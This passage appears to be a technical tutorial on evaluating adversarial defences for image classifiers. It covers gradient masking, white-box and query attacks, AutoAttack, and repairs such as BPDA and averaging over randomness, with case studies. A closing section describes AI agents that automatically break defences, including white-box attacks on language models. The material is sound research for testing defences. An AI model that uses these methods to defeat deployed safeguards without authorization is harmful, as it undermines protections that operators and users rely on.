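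Testing whether the two error rates differ would show that the white-box attack is significantly stronger on average, but it would not account for the 60 images that attack missed. The standard error of the five-point difference is 1.3 points because both attacks ran on the same images. With two separate samples, it would be 2.2 points.

### A reference case

The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model that Uesato and colleagues attacked is an example of a healthy result. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on 0.2% of images. With 1,000 test images, that is two, and an exact 95% interval for the true share runs from 0.02% to 0.7%. Combining the attacks would leave robust accuracy at about 46.8%, almost the same as under PGD alone.

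SPSA had a fair chance of finding more, because it ran for up to 100 steps with 8,192 slope estimates per step, 32 times as many as in the SPSA tests of models trained on single-step attacks. Uesato and colleagues also compared the margins that the two attacks reached on each image. The margins were similar for almost all images, and SPSA did significantly better on only a few. Comparing margins is more sensitive than counting successes because it also covers images that neither attack breaks. If a query attack regularly reaches much lower margins than PGD on those images, PGD is failing to find stronger perturbations.

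### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in their 2020 paper, builds the per-image worst case into a standard test. It combines three gradient attacks with a query attack, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

1. **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the search has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.
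2. **APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, and aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also aiming at nine classes.
4. **Square Attack** runs once with 5,000 queries.

The basic form of the loss in APGD-DLR, before it is aimed at a particular class, is

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

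where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 multiplies the top and the bottom equally and leaves the loss unchanged. The large logits that defeat cross-entropy on distilled models therefore have no effect on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. Square Attack alone found lower robust accuracy than the original evaluation on 17 of the 49, including all nine MNIST models. A few of these differences may be due to chance, since some of the original papers tested only a subset of the images.

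The table shows the accuracy of five of the models under each attack. The budgets are 0.3 for the MNIST model, 0.031 for k-Winners-Take-All, and 8/255 for the rest.

| Defended model | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained (Mądry and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature Scatter, CIFAR-10 | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
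| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Trained for provable robustness, MNIST | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% |

The PGD-trained model, tested on 10,000 images, is a second reference point for results without signs of gradient masking. The four attacks together broke only 0.24% more images than APGD-DLR alone, so Square Attack succeeded where APGD-DLR failed on at most 0.24% of the images.

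On Feature Scatter, another form of adversarial training, Square Attack beats APGD-CE by more than five points but loses to APGD-DLR by almost 22. An evaluator who used only the cross-entropy loss would see a reversal that disappears when the DLR loss is added.

Square Attack beats every gradient attack on k-Winners-Take-All, whose output jumps with small changes to the input. Croce and Hein therefore ran Square Attack again with twice as many queries and ten restarts, which reduced accuracy on 500 images to 8.0%. A longer run makes sense whenever Square Attack lowers the combined result, because the gradient attacks are then unreliable on that model and Square Attack may find more adversarial examples that they missed.

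A reversal does not imply a weak model. On the MNIST model, Square Attack found adversarial examples for at least 0.9% of images where APGD-DLR found none. Yet the model's robust accuracy has been proven to be at least 93.32%, so the four attacks together had already succeeded on nearly all the images where an attack could succeed.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, also allows for stronger attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy for each of more than 120 defences. Neither figure shows which attack lowered the accuracy. A paper that reports only "18.50% under AutoAttack" for k-Winners-Take-All leaves out the most informative part of the result, so authors should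 also give the accuracy under each attack.

### How large a share should cause concern

There is no agreed threshold for the share of black-box-only successes. Carlini and colleagues write that there should be "very few instances" but don't give a number. Judging by the two PGD-trained CIFAR-10 models, a few tenths of a percent seems normal. On k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack succeeded where APGD-DLR failed on at least 11.9% of images. A share above about 1% on CIFAR-10 seems large enough to need an explanation, but this judgement is based on only a handful of models. The share is often larger on MNIST models. On the PGD-trained one, for example, Square Attack beat the best gradient attack by two points.

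A better baseline is the white-box attack's own variability. The evaluator can rerun PGD from new random starting points and count the images that only the second run breaks. If the second run adds 1% of images and the black-box attack also adds 1%, the black-box attack may have found nothing that another PGD run wouldn't find. If the second run adds 0.1% and the black-box attack adds 3%, the black-box attack is finding adversarial examples that gradients don't lead to.

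How much the share matters also depends on the robustness that a paper reports. In the two-by-two table, the 60 images on which only the black-box attack succeeded are 12% of the 500 that had seemed robust. On the model that Uesato and colleagues tested, the corresponding figure is about 0.4%.

### Numerical measures of masking

Black-box attacks are slow and sensitive to their settings, so in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Carlos Gomes looked for cheaper numbers that show how strongly a model masks its gradients. The paper proposes five:

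- the average length of the gradient;
- the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD find, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated;
- the error from treating the logit of the predicted class as a linear function of the pixels;
- the average cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations at successive steps, which is low if the attack keeps changing course;
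- the similarity between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest point where the label changes.

Gomes compared these measures across 25 CIFAR-10 models and recommends two, the similarity between FGSM and PGD and the similarity between successive PGD perturbations. Both correlated strongly with the difference between a model's accuracy under FGSM and under stronger attacks. The last measure on the list worked worst, possibly because it relies on another attack to find the nearest boundary. Gomes warns that the values also depend on the network's architecture, so an evaluator first needs the score of a robust model of the same kind.

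The table gives the results for four of the models at 8/255.

| Model | FGSM–PGD similarity | Successive PGD similarity | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained | 0.72 | 0.59 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 0.31 | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% |
| FGSM-trained, collapsed | 0.07 | 0.06 | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training | 0.06 | 0.04 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

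The recommended measures separate the PGD-trained model from the collapsed one, but they give the lowest scores to an ordinary network on which PGD works perfectly. Feature Scatter scores much better than that network, even though PGD misses the most adversarial examples on it. The measures therefore seem to show how badly a single gradient step misleads an attacker. That is useful for monitoring single-step training, but an evaluator who already uses PGD needs to know what PGD misses. The similarity between FGSM and PGD can't show this, because it uses PGD's result as the reference.

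Comparing average accuracies would also miss the gradient masking in Feature Scatter. Its accuracy was 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under SPSA, but AutoAttack reduced it to 39.0%.

### How papers report a pass

Papers often report the absence of masking in a single sentence. Reddy and colleagues, whose defence imitates how the primate eye samples an image, say in their abstract that they verified their mechanisms do not suffer from gradient obfuscation. Most of their attacks were PGD with only five steps, but the improvement from their mechanisms hardly changed when they tried 20.

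Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, protect a malware classifier by rounding its input features more coarsely when the classifier is uncertain. They estimate that uncertainty from ten random passes through the network. Rounding and randomness can both mask gradients, so the defence needs checking for this. Gradient attacks succeeded on 31.2% to 37.2% of samples, Square Attack on 24.3% and HopSkipJump on 18.7%. They conclude that the robustness is genuine.

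These figures are too weak to support that conclusion. Square Attack was limited to 5,000 queries and HopSkipJump to 3,000, while other researchers have used 20,000 and 50,000 on defended models. The paper gives no success rate for either attack on the undefended classifier, so readers can't tell whether they work on this kind of data. The gradient attacks also used different perturbation budgets, 0.3 for FGSM and 0.1 for PGD.

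The paper also compares only averages. PGD succeeded on 35.2% of samples. If Square Attack had used the same samples and budget, the combined success rate could be anywhere from 35.2%, if it succeeded only on samples that PGD also broke, to 59.5%, if the two attacks had no successes in common. The two-by-two table would give the exact rate, and it can be filled in without running more attacks if the results for each sample are still available.

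### A pass that later failed

The clearest warning comes from Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. Their training method moves the network's internal features for each class towards a learned centre and away from the centres of other classes, so that a small perturbation shouldn't move an image from one class to another. They combined it with PGD training and tested the model on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.03. The model correctly labelled 91.9% of unaltered images, 46.7% of images attacked with white-box PGD, and 88.8% of PGD examples transferred from an ordinary VGG-19.

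They cited this comparison as evidence that the defence does not mask its gradients. They also pointed out that iterative attacks beat single-step ones, larger budgets lowered accuracy, and an unlimited budget lowered it to zero. Together, these results ruled out four of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had listed.

Neither attack was strong. Adversarial examples made on an undefended surrogate rarely fool an adversarially trained model, and even the strongest of the three surrogates, a PGD-trained network, left 71.7% accuracy. The PGD attack took ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ from a random start, so it could move each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ from its starting point, although the allowed range is $2\epsilon$ wide. A value that started at the lower limit could only return to its original value. However, removing the random start made little difference, leaving 46.0%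 accuracy.

When Croce and Hein tested the defence at 8/255, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.28%, or 28 of 10,000 images. APGD-CE alone reduced accuracy to 8.16%, although it maximizes the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary PGD. The white-box attack in the original paper had missed adversarial examples for a large part of the test set, and the transfer attack was too weak to reveal this.

Square Attack, a query attack, left 33.91% accuracy, well below the 46.7% in the original paper, which suggests that a query attack would have signalled a problem. But Croce and Hein list 32.32% as the defence's reported accuracy, and their copy of the model was also slightly less accurate on unaltered images, so they may have tested a different version. Measured against 32.32%, Square Attack is slightly weaker than the reported attack, and comparing averages would again have shown no sign of a problem.

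The defense would probably still have failed an image-by-image comparison. Nearly all of the 32.32% of images that survived the reported attack were vulnerable, and Square Attack broke about two thirds of the whole test set. If its successes had been unrelated to those of the reported attack, the images that only Square Attack broke would have made up about 21% of the test set. The real overlap was probably larger, because some images are easier for any attack to break, but even a tenth of that 21% would have been about ten times the share in the reference case.

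Naseer and colleagues still included the defence among the state-of-the-art methods they compared with their own. For such comparisons, Carlini and colleagues advise reporting an earlier defence's accuracy under the strongest known attack instead of the figure in its original paper.

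## Finding the cause and repairing the white-box attack

When a black-box attack succeeds where the white-box attack failed, it gives the evaluator some of the adversarial examples that the white-box attack missed. The evaluator can then examine the gradient between the original inputs and these examples, which usually narrows the cause to one or two candidates. The next step is to change one part of the white-box attack at a time until the attack finds the examples it had missed.

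### Working back from the missed examples

The evaluator first saves every black-box-only success to disk. A separate script then checks that each image is within the budget and still fools the original model. Even experienced attackers need this check. In the first version of their report on the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence, Zhang and colleagues used perturbations up to ten times too large because each stage of their attack measured its budget from the previous stage's result. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug.

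It also helps to set aside half of the saved images to check that a repair tuned on 30 missed images also works on another 30.

The next step is to start the gradient attack from the black-box adversarial example $x_b$ instead of the original image $x$, while still measuring the budget from $x$. If the loss keeps rising, the gradient works in that region, and the attack fails because it can't reach the region from $x$. If the attack returns to a correctly labelled image, the gradient or the loss is misleading even near $x_b$. If the image doesn't change, the gradient is zero.

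The evaluator then computes the loss along the straight line between the two images,

$$\varphi(t)=L\big(h(x+t(x_b-x)),y\big),\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

Every point on this line is within the budget if $x_b$ is. In the earlier one-pixel example, where a shift of $s$ changes the loss by $s-s^3$, the missed adversarial example is at $s=-2$. Along the line towards it, the loss first falls by 0.38, returns to its starting level halfway and ends 6 higher. An attack that starts at the original image and only increases the loss will not cross that dip. On a distilled model, the loss would instead look flat for a while and then rise steeply. If the loss rises steadily all the way, a working gradient attack should have made progress, so the cause is more likely to be a bug or too few steps.

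The same line reveals gradients that the software computes wrongly. The slope of $\varphi$ at $t=0$ should equal the inner product of the gradient with $x_b-x$. If the loss values at two nearby points on the line show a clear slope but the inner product is zero, some component is blocking the gradient.

### Zero, random and exploding gradients

The next step needs only a few direct measurements on about ten images. The evaluator counts gradients that are exactly zero, infinite or undefined, and computes each gradient twice. If the two results differ, the model is random. If they agree but the gradient changes direction completely a tiny distance away, the loss surface is jagged.

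Pintor and colleagues turned such checks into numbers. Their measure of roughness compares the loss $L_0$ at an image with the losses $L_i$ at $s=100$ random points very close to it:

$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\,1\right).$$

The points are at most 0.001 from the image in the $\ell_2$ norm, about a quarter of one intensity level on a single colour value. If the loss is 0.50 at the image and differs by 0.08 on average at these points, $V$ is 16%, above the 10% alarm threshold. Random models and jagged deterministic ones both trigger the alarm, so the evaluator still has to compute the gradient twice to tell them apart.

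### One change at a time

An evaluator who changes the loss, the number of steps and the treatment of randomness at the same time can't tell from a better result which one was at fault. The table lists common symptoms and the repair to try first for each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Zero gradient, and probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 | Saturated softmax | A loss on the logits |
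| Zero or undefined gradient, but ordinary logits | A component without a useful derivative | A differentiable stand-in (BPDA) |
| Different gradients for the same image | Randomness in the model | Averaging over the randomness |
| Gradient direction changes abruptly nearby, without randomness | Jagged loss surface | Averaging over small changes to the image |
| Loss dips before it rises along the line | A bend near the image | Random starts, or larger steps at the beginning |
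| Loss still rising at the last step | Attack stopped early | More steps, then a different step size |
| Loss rises but the label stays the same | Loss is a poor proxy for misclassification | A margin loss, aimed at each wrong class in turn |
| Attack passes a misclassified image but returns another | Bug | Keep the best image found |

Problems with the gradient should be fixed first, because taking more steps doesn't help when the gradient is zero. A random start is easy to try, and a random first step alone strengthened the attack on the Inception v3 network trained on single-step attacks. Attacking the logits, which defeated defensive distillation, requires changing only one line of code. The stand-in and the averaging need more explanation.

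Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, is Athalye and colleagues' remedy for a blocked layer. Suppose that the defended model is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the component without a useful derivative. The attack runs the real $g$ when it computes the model's output, but uses a smooth approximation $\tilde g$ when it computes the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\approx J_{\tilde g}(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

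The simplest choice is $\tilde g(x)=x$, which makes the matrix of derivatives $J_{\tilde g}$ the identity. For example, a defence might round each pixel value to the nearest tenth. It turns 0.43 into 0.4, and the true gradient is zero because a slightly larger value would still become 0.4. BPDA still raises the pixel if the classifier's loss rises with its input. With a budget of 8/255, the value can reach 0.461, which the defence rounds to 0.5, increasing the loss. Unlike a transfer attack on the bare classifier, BPDA evaluates the classifier at $g(x)$, the image it actually receives. The identity is a good approximation only if $g$ leaves the image roughly unchanged. Otherwise, the evaluator can train a network to imitate $g$ and differentiate that network instead.

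For a random model, the attack follows the average gradient over $n$ independent draws $r_i$ of the model's randomness, a technique known as expectation over transformation (EoT):

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(h_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(h_{r_i}(x),y\big).$$

The noise in this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 draws reduce it tenfold but take a hundred times the computation. If the model is deterministic but jagged, the attack can smooth it by averaging over random changes to the image instead.

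### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned this kind of debugging into a semi-automatic procedure. It uses six indicators, each tied to a known failure and a repair. Two check for unavailable gradients and unstable loss values on ten images before the attack. Three more check afterwards whether the attack found an adversarial example but returned something else, whether its best loss was still improving by at least 1% of its total range over the last ten steps, and whether it fooled a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself. If the attack still fails and none of these explains it, the last indicator removes the perturbation budget. An unlimited attack can turn any image into any other, so if it fails, the search is stuck.

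They tried this on seven defences, using 100 test images for each and a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 0.5 on MNIST. The table gives robust accuracy. APGD is the self-tuning version of PGD from AutoAttack, and its column shows the better result from two loss functions.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD | Repaired attack | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% | Loss on the logits |
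| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 28% | 9% | Average over 2,000 noisy copies of the image |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% | Averaging, more steps |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 100 steps instead of 10 |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77% | 3% | 1% | More steps, normalized gradient |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% | BPDA, higher-confidence examples |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% | More steps, avoiding the "reject" class |

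A strong general attack produces most of the drop in accuracy on four of these defences, if the evaluator runs it with more than one loss. On the distilled network, APGD left 99% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with the DLR loss. Neither loss helped much against JPEG compression, because APGD could only attack the undefended network and transfer the result. The 9% accuracy on k-Winners-Take-All is close to the 8.0% that Square Attack reached in the longer run described earlier. The test images differ, but a repaired gradient attack and a query attack should agree roughly this closely.

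The indicators can raise false alarms and miss real failures. On six recently published defences, five of them listed on RobustBench, the unlimited attack failed on between two and ten of ten images. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, but they didn't repair the attacks and show lower accuracy, so this result is only a reason to investigate further. They also warn that when no indicator is triggered, this only rules out the failures they know about.

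RobustBench flags an evaluation if the black-box Square Attack yields a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues regard their indicators as a way to find the same problems with less computation. Using both seems better, because a query attack can expose a failure that nobody has catalogued, and the indicators can then help to explain it.

### Zero gradients in ballot classifiers

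Masking can also arise in models that nobody tried to defend. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They imagined an attacker who prints the ballots and wants empty bubbles to count as votes. Standard gradient attacks mostly failed on the convolutional networks they trained. A budget of 255/255 lets an attacker replace the whole image, so a working attack should succeed, yet a small residual network, ResNet-20, still labelled every attacked image correctly.

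The researchers ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles and checked the first gradient. For this ResNet-20, the gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 images. For a simpler convolutional network, it was zero on all 500 marked bubbles and none of the empty ones, and for a linear classifier it was never zero.

They traced the zeros to the last layer by recomputing it by hand for two similar-looking marks:

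- One mark had logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The softmax should give the second class a probability of about $3\times10^{-43}$, but the computation returned zero. The gradient vanished with it.
- The other had logits of 18.5 and −18.1. The second probability came out as $1.3\times10^{-16}$, which is tiny but enough for a usable gradient.

The lead in the first case is 98, less than the 104 at which values fall below the smallest positive 32-bit number and become zero. But 32-bit numbers lose precision below about $10^{-38}$, and some hardware rounds these to zero, so a lead of about 87 can be enough to produce a zero. Graphics processors often use a still coarser format for convolutions, which Mahmood and colleagues expect to make zeros more common. The logits probably grew this large because the task is so easy. The networks trained on plain bubbles were right at least 99.9% of the time, and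 cross-entropy loss keeps falling as confidence in the right answer rises.

The obvious repair was the DLR loss, but it divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and a ballot classifier has only two classes. Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator, the difference between the two logits. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-20 networks under APGD with each loss. One network was trained on plain bubbles, and the other was also trained on artificial marks close to the borderline.

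| Training images | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain bubbles | Modified DLR | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| With borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks | Modified DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rows of each pair differed only in the loss, so the repair also confirms the diagnosis. On CaiT, a vision transformer, the two losses gave almost identical results, as expected when the gradient is sound.

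A larger budget made the cross-entropy attack on the second network weaker, which is another warning sign. The repaired attack also failed on the first network at 8/255, so that network may be robust to small changes even though its gradients vanish. However, Mahmood and colleagues used only white-box attacks, so running Square Attack on the logits would be a useful test of the 100% result.

### Two compression defences with opposite diagnoses

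Compressing an image and restoring it can remove an adversarial perturbation, but it can also ruin the gradient. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested several compression models in front of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy at 8/255 for three of them. Hyperprior and CRDR are neural networks, and CRDR's setting for how realistic the restored image should look is at its highest. The transferred attack is PGD run on the ResNet-50 alone.

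| Defence | No attack | Transferred PGD | PGD through the defence | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.02% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% |

Hyperprior shows a clear reversal, in which PGD with the true gradients achieves nothing while an attack that ignores the defence cuts accuracy by more than fifty points. As a control, Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers. After 400 steps the model kept 78.7% accuracy with the random numbers and 79.2% with the real gradient, so the real gradient was no better than noise. Treating the compression as if it left the image unchanged nearly broke the defence, and using a trained approximation of the compression broke it.

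Of these attacks on CRDR, the one using the true gradients did best and the one ignoring the defence hardly worked, as expected of a model without severe masking. PGD's advantage is even larger than the table shows, because PGD took only ten steps while the attack with the trained stand-in took 100. On a subset of 5,000 images, PGD reduced accuracy to 8.9% after 100 steps and 6.5% after 400.

The unequal step counts also made the trained stand-in look stronger than PGD at 16/255, where it left CRDR with 8.0% accuracy and ten-step PGD left 13.9%. Most or all of this advantage came from stopping PGD early, since PGD lowered accuracy to 2.5% after 100 steps in Räber and colleagues' longer runs. They suggest instead that masking increases at large budgets.

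They conclude that realistic restorations make a defence harder to attack for reasons other than masking. The long runs support a weaker version of this claim. After 400 steps at 8/255, CRDR kept 6.5% accuracy at high realism and 1.5% at low realism, a real but small difference, and accuracy was still falling between 200 and 400 steps.

A stand-in can also be a simpler version of the defence itself. One variant compressed each image with JPEG 50 times in a row. Its accuracy was 67.9% when PGD computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.1% when PGD computed them through a single round.

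A trained stand-in can also fail. Räber and colleagues used one to attack a purifier with a diffusion model, which restores images by gradually removing noise. Accuracy on 100 images was 69%, about the same as without an attack. They think the stand-in couldn't capture how much the purifier's output varies from run to run. When they instead computed the real gradient through a shortened version of the purifier, accuracy fell to about 28% on 64 images that had been labelled correctly before the attack. Such gradient computations also need checking. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier results for diffusion purifiers relied on incorrect gradients.

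### Ensemble Everything Everywhere, step by step

Zhang and colleagues repaired their attack on this defence in stages. They first plotted the loss around an image, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was full of spikes. When they fixed the model's random choices, it became much smoother, but a large local minimum remained, so randomness could not be the only cause.

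Zhang and colleagues suspected CrossMax, the rule that combines the predictions from different layers. It rescales each layer's scores and then uses, for each class, the third-highest score across the layers. A small change to the image can switch which layer supplies that score, which probably explains why the gradient is a poor guide. When they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, the model became easy to attack. But CrossMax might have been making the original model robust, so they tried the images from this attack on the original defence, and many still fooled it.

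The table gives accuracy on 100 images at 8/255, averaged over ten runs. Each row marked with a plus sign adds a change to the attack in the row above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + crafted on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
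| + more averaging, tuned steps, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The transfer step made the largest single difference on CIFAR-10, at 21 points. The copy shares the defended model's parameters, so this is formally a white-box attack, but it works for the same reason as a transfer attack from a surrogate without the defence. The last row combines several changes, so the final 16 points can't be attributed to any one of them. In a separate test on 32 images, averaging over more than 100 draws brought no consistent improvement.

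The inventors had argued that the model's gradients look meaningful to people, and an unbounded attack that targets "cat" does produce an image that looks something like a cat. Many robust models have this property, but this model has it and is barely robust, so the property doesn't rule out gradient masking.

### When to stop

The repair is finished when the black-box attack succeeds on almost no images that the white-box attack misses. Suppose the white-box error rate was 50%, and 60 of 1,000 images were black-box-only successes. If the repaired attack raises the error rate to 57% and leaves three black-box-only successes, they make up 0.3% of the images, about the same as for healthy models. The evaluator should then rerun the black-box attack with new random choices on the images that survived, because the first run may have missed some that it could have broken.

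If 25 such images remain, the repair is incomplete, and the figure to report is the percentage of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack. Zhang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 11.3% under their PGD attack and 13.8% under a second attack based on APGD, but the model classified only 10.9% of images correctly under both.

Zhang and colleagues also used a test by Zimmerman and colleagues that needs no black-box attack. The evaluator retrains the defended model's last layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack on this altered model. A sound attack should succeed every time. The attack from the original Ensemble Everything Everywhere evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time, so this test would have exposed the problem before publication.

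### Automated diagnosis and AI agents

Some of this work is easy to automate. Talluri's AUTO-ART, an open-source testing framework, screens models for gradient masking before it runs attacks that need a lot of compute. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged on CIFAR-10 had masked gradients. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screen missed, which matters more to an evaluator.

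*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do the whole job. An agent receives the code of a published image defence and has to write an attack that reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The benchmark has 51 implementations from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a course. The agent works through four steps: get the model to run, make it differentiable, get FGSM to work, and extend it to an iterative attack.

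In March 2025 the best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run, made 22 differentiable, attacked 13 successfully with FGSM and broke 11. In one case it wrote a stand-in for a blocked component, as in BPDA, but the stand-in's gradient was the sum of the input pixels and contained no information about the defence. The agent could do much of the programming but not the diagnosis, and it never found the right repair when a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way.

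In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report better results with later models. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences, and several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. These models are now several generations old, and current agents can probably do considerably more. The benchmark's criterion for a broken defence is also lenient for an evaluator's purposes. A defence whose accuracy falls from 90% to 44% counts as broken, even if a fully repaired attack would reduce it to 10%.

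More recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) still described human experts as succeeding where existing automated attacks had failed. Five months later, *Claudini* (2026) had agents propose, program and test new white-box attacks in a loop without human help, and the resulting attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper recommends such a search as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. The agents optimized a score and did not have to explain why earlier attacks failed. However, an evaluator could run the same kind of search on the cases where only the black-box attack succeeded, scoring each new white-box attack by how many of those cases it still misses.
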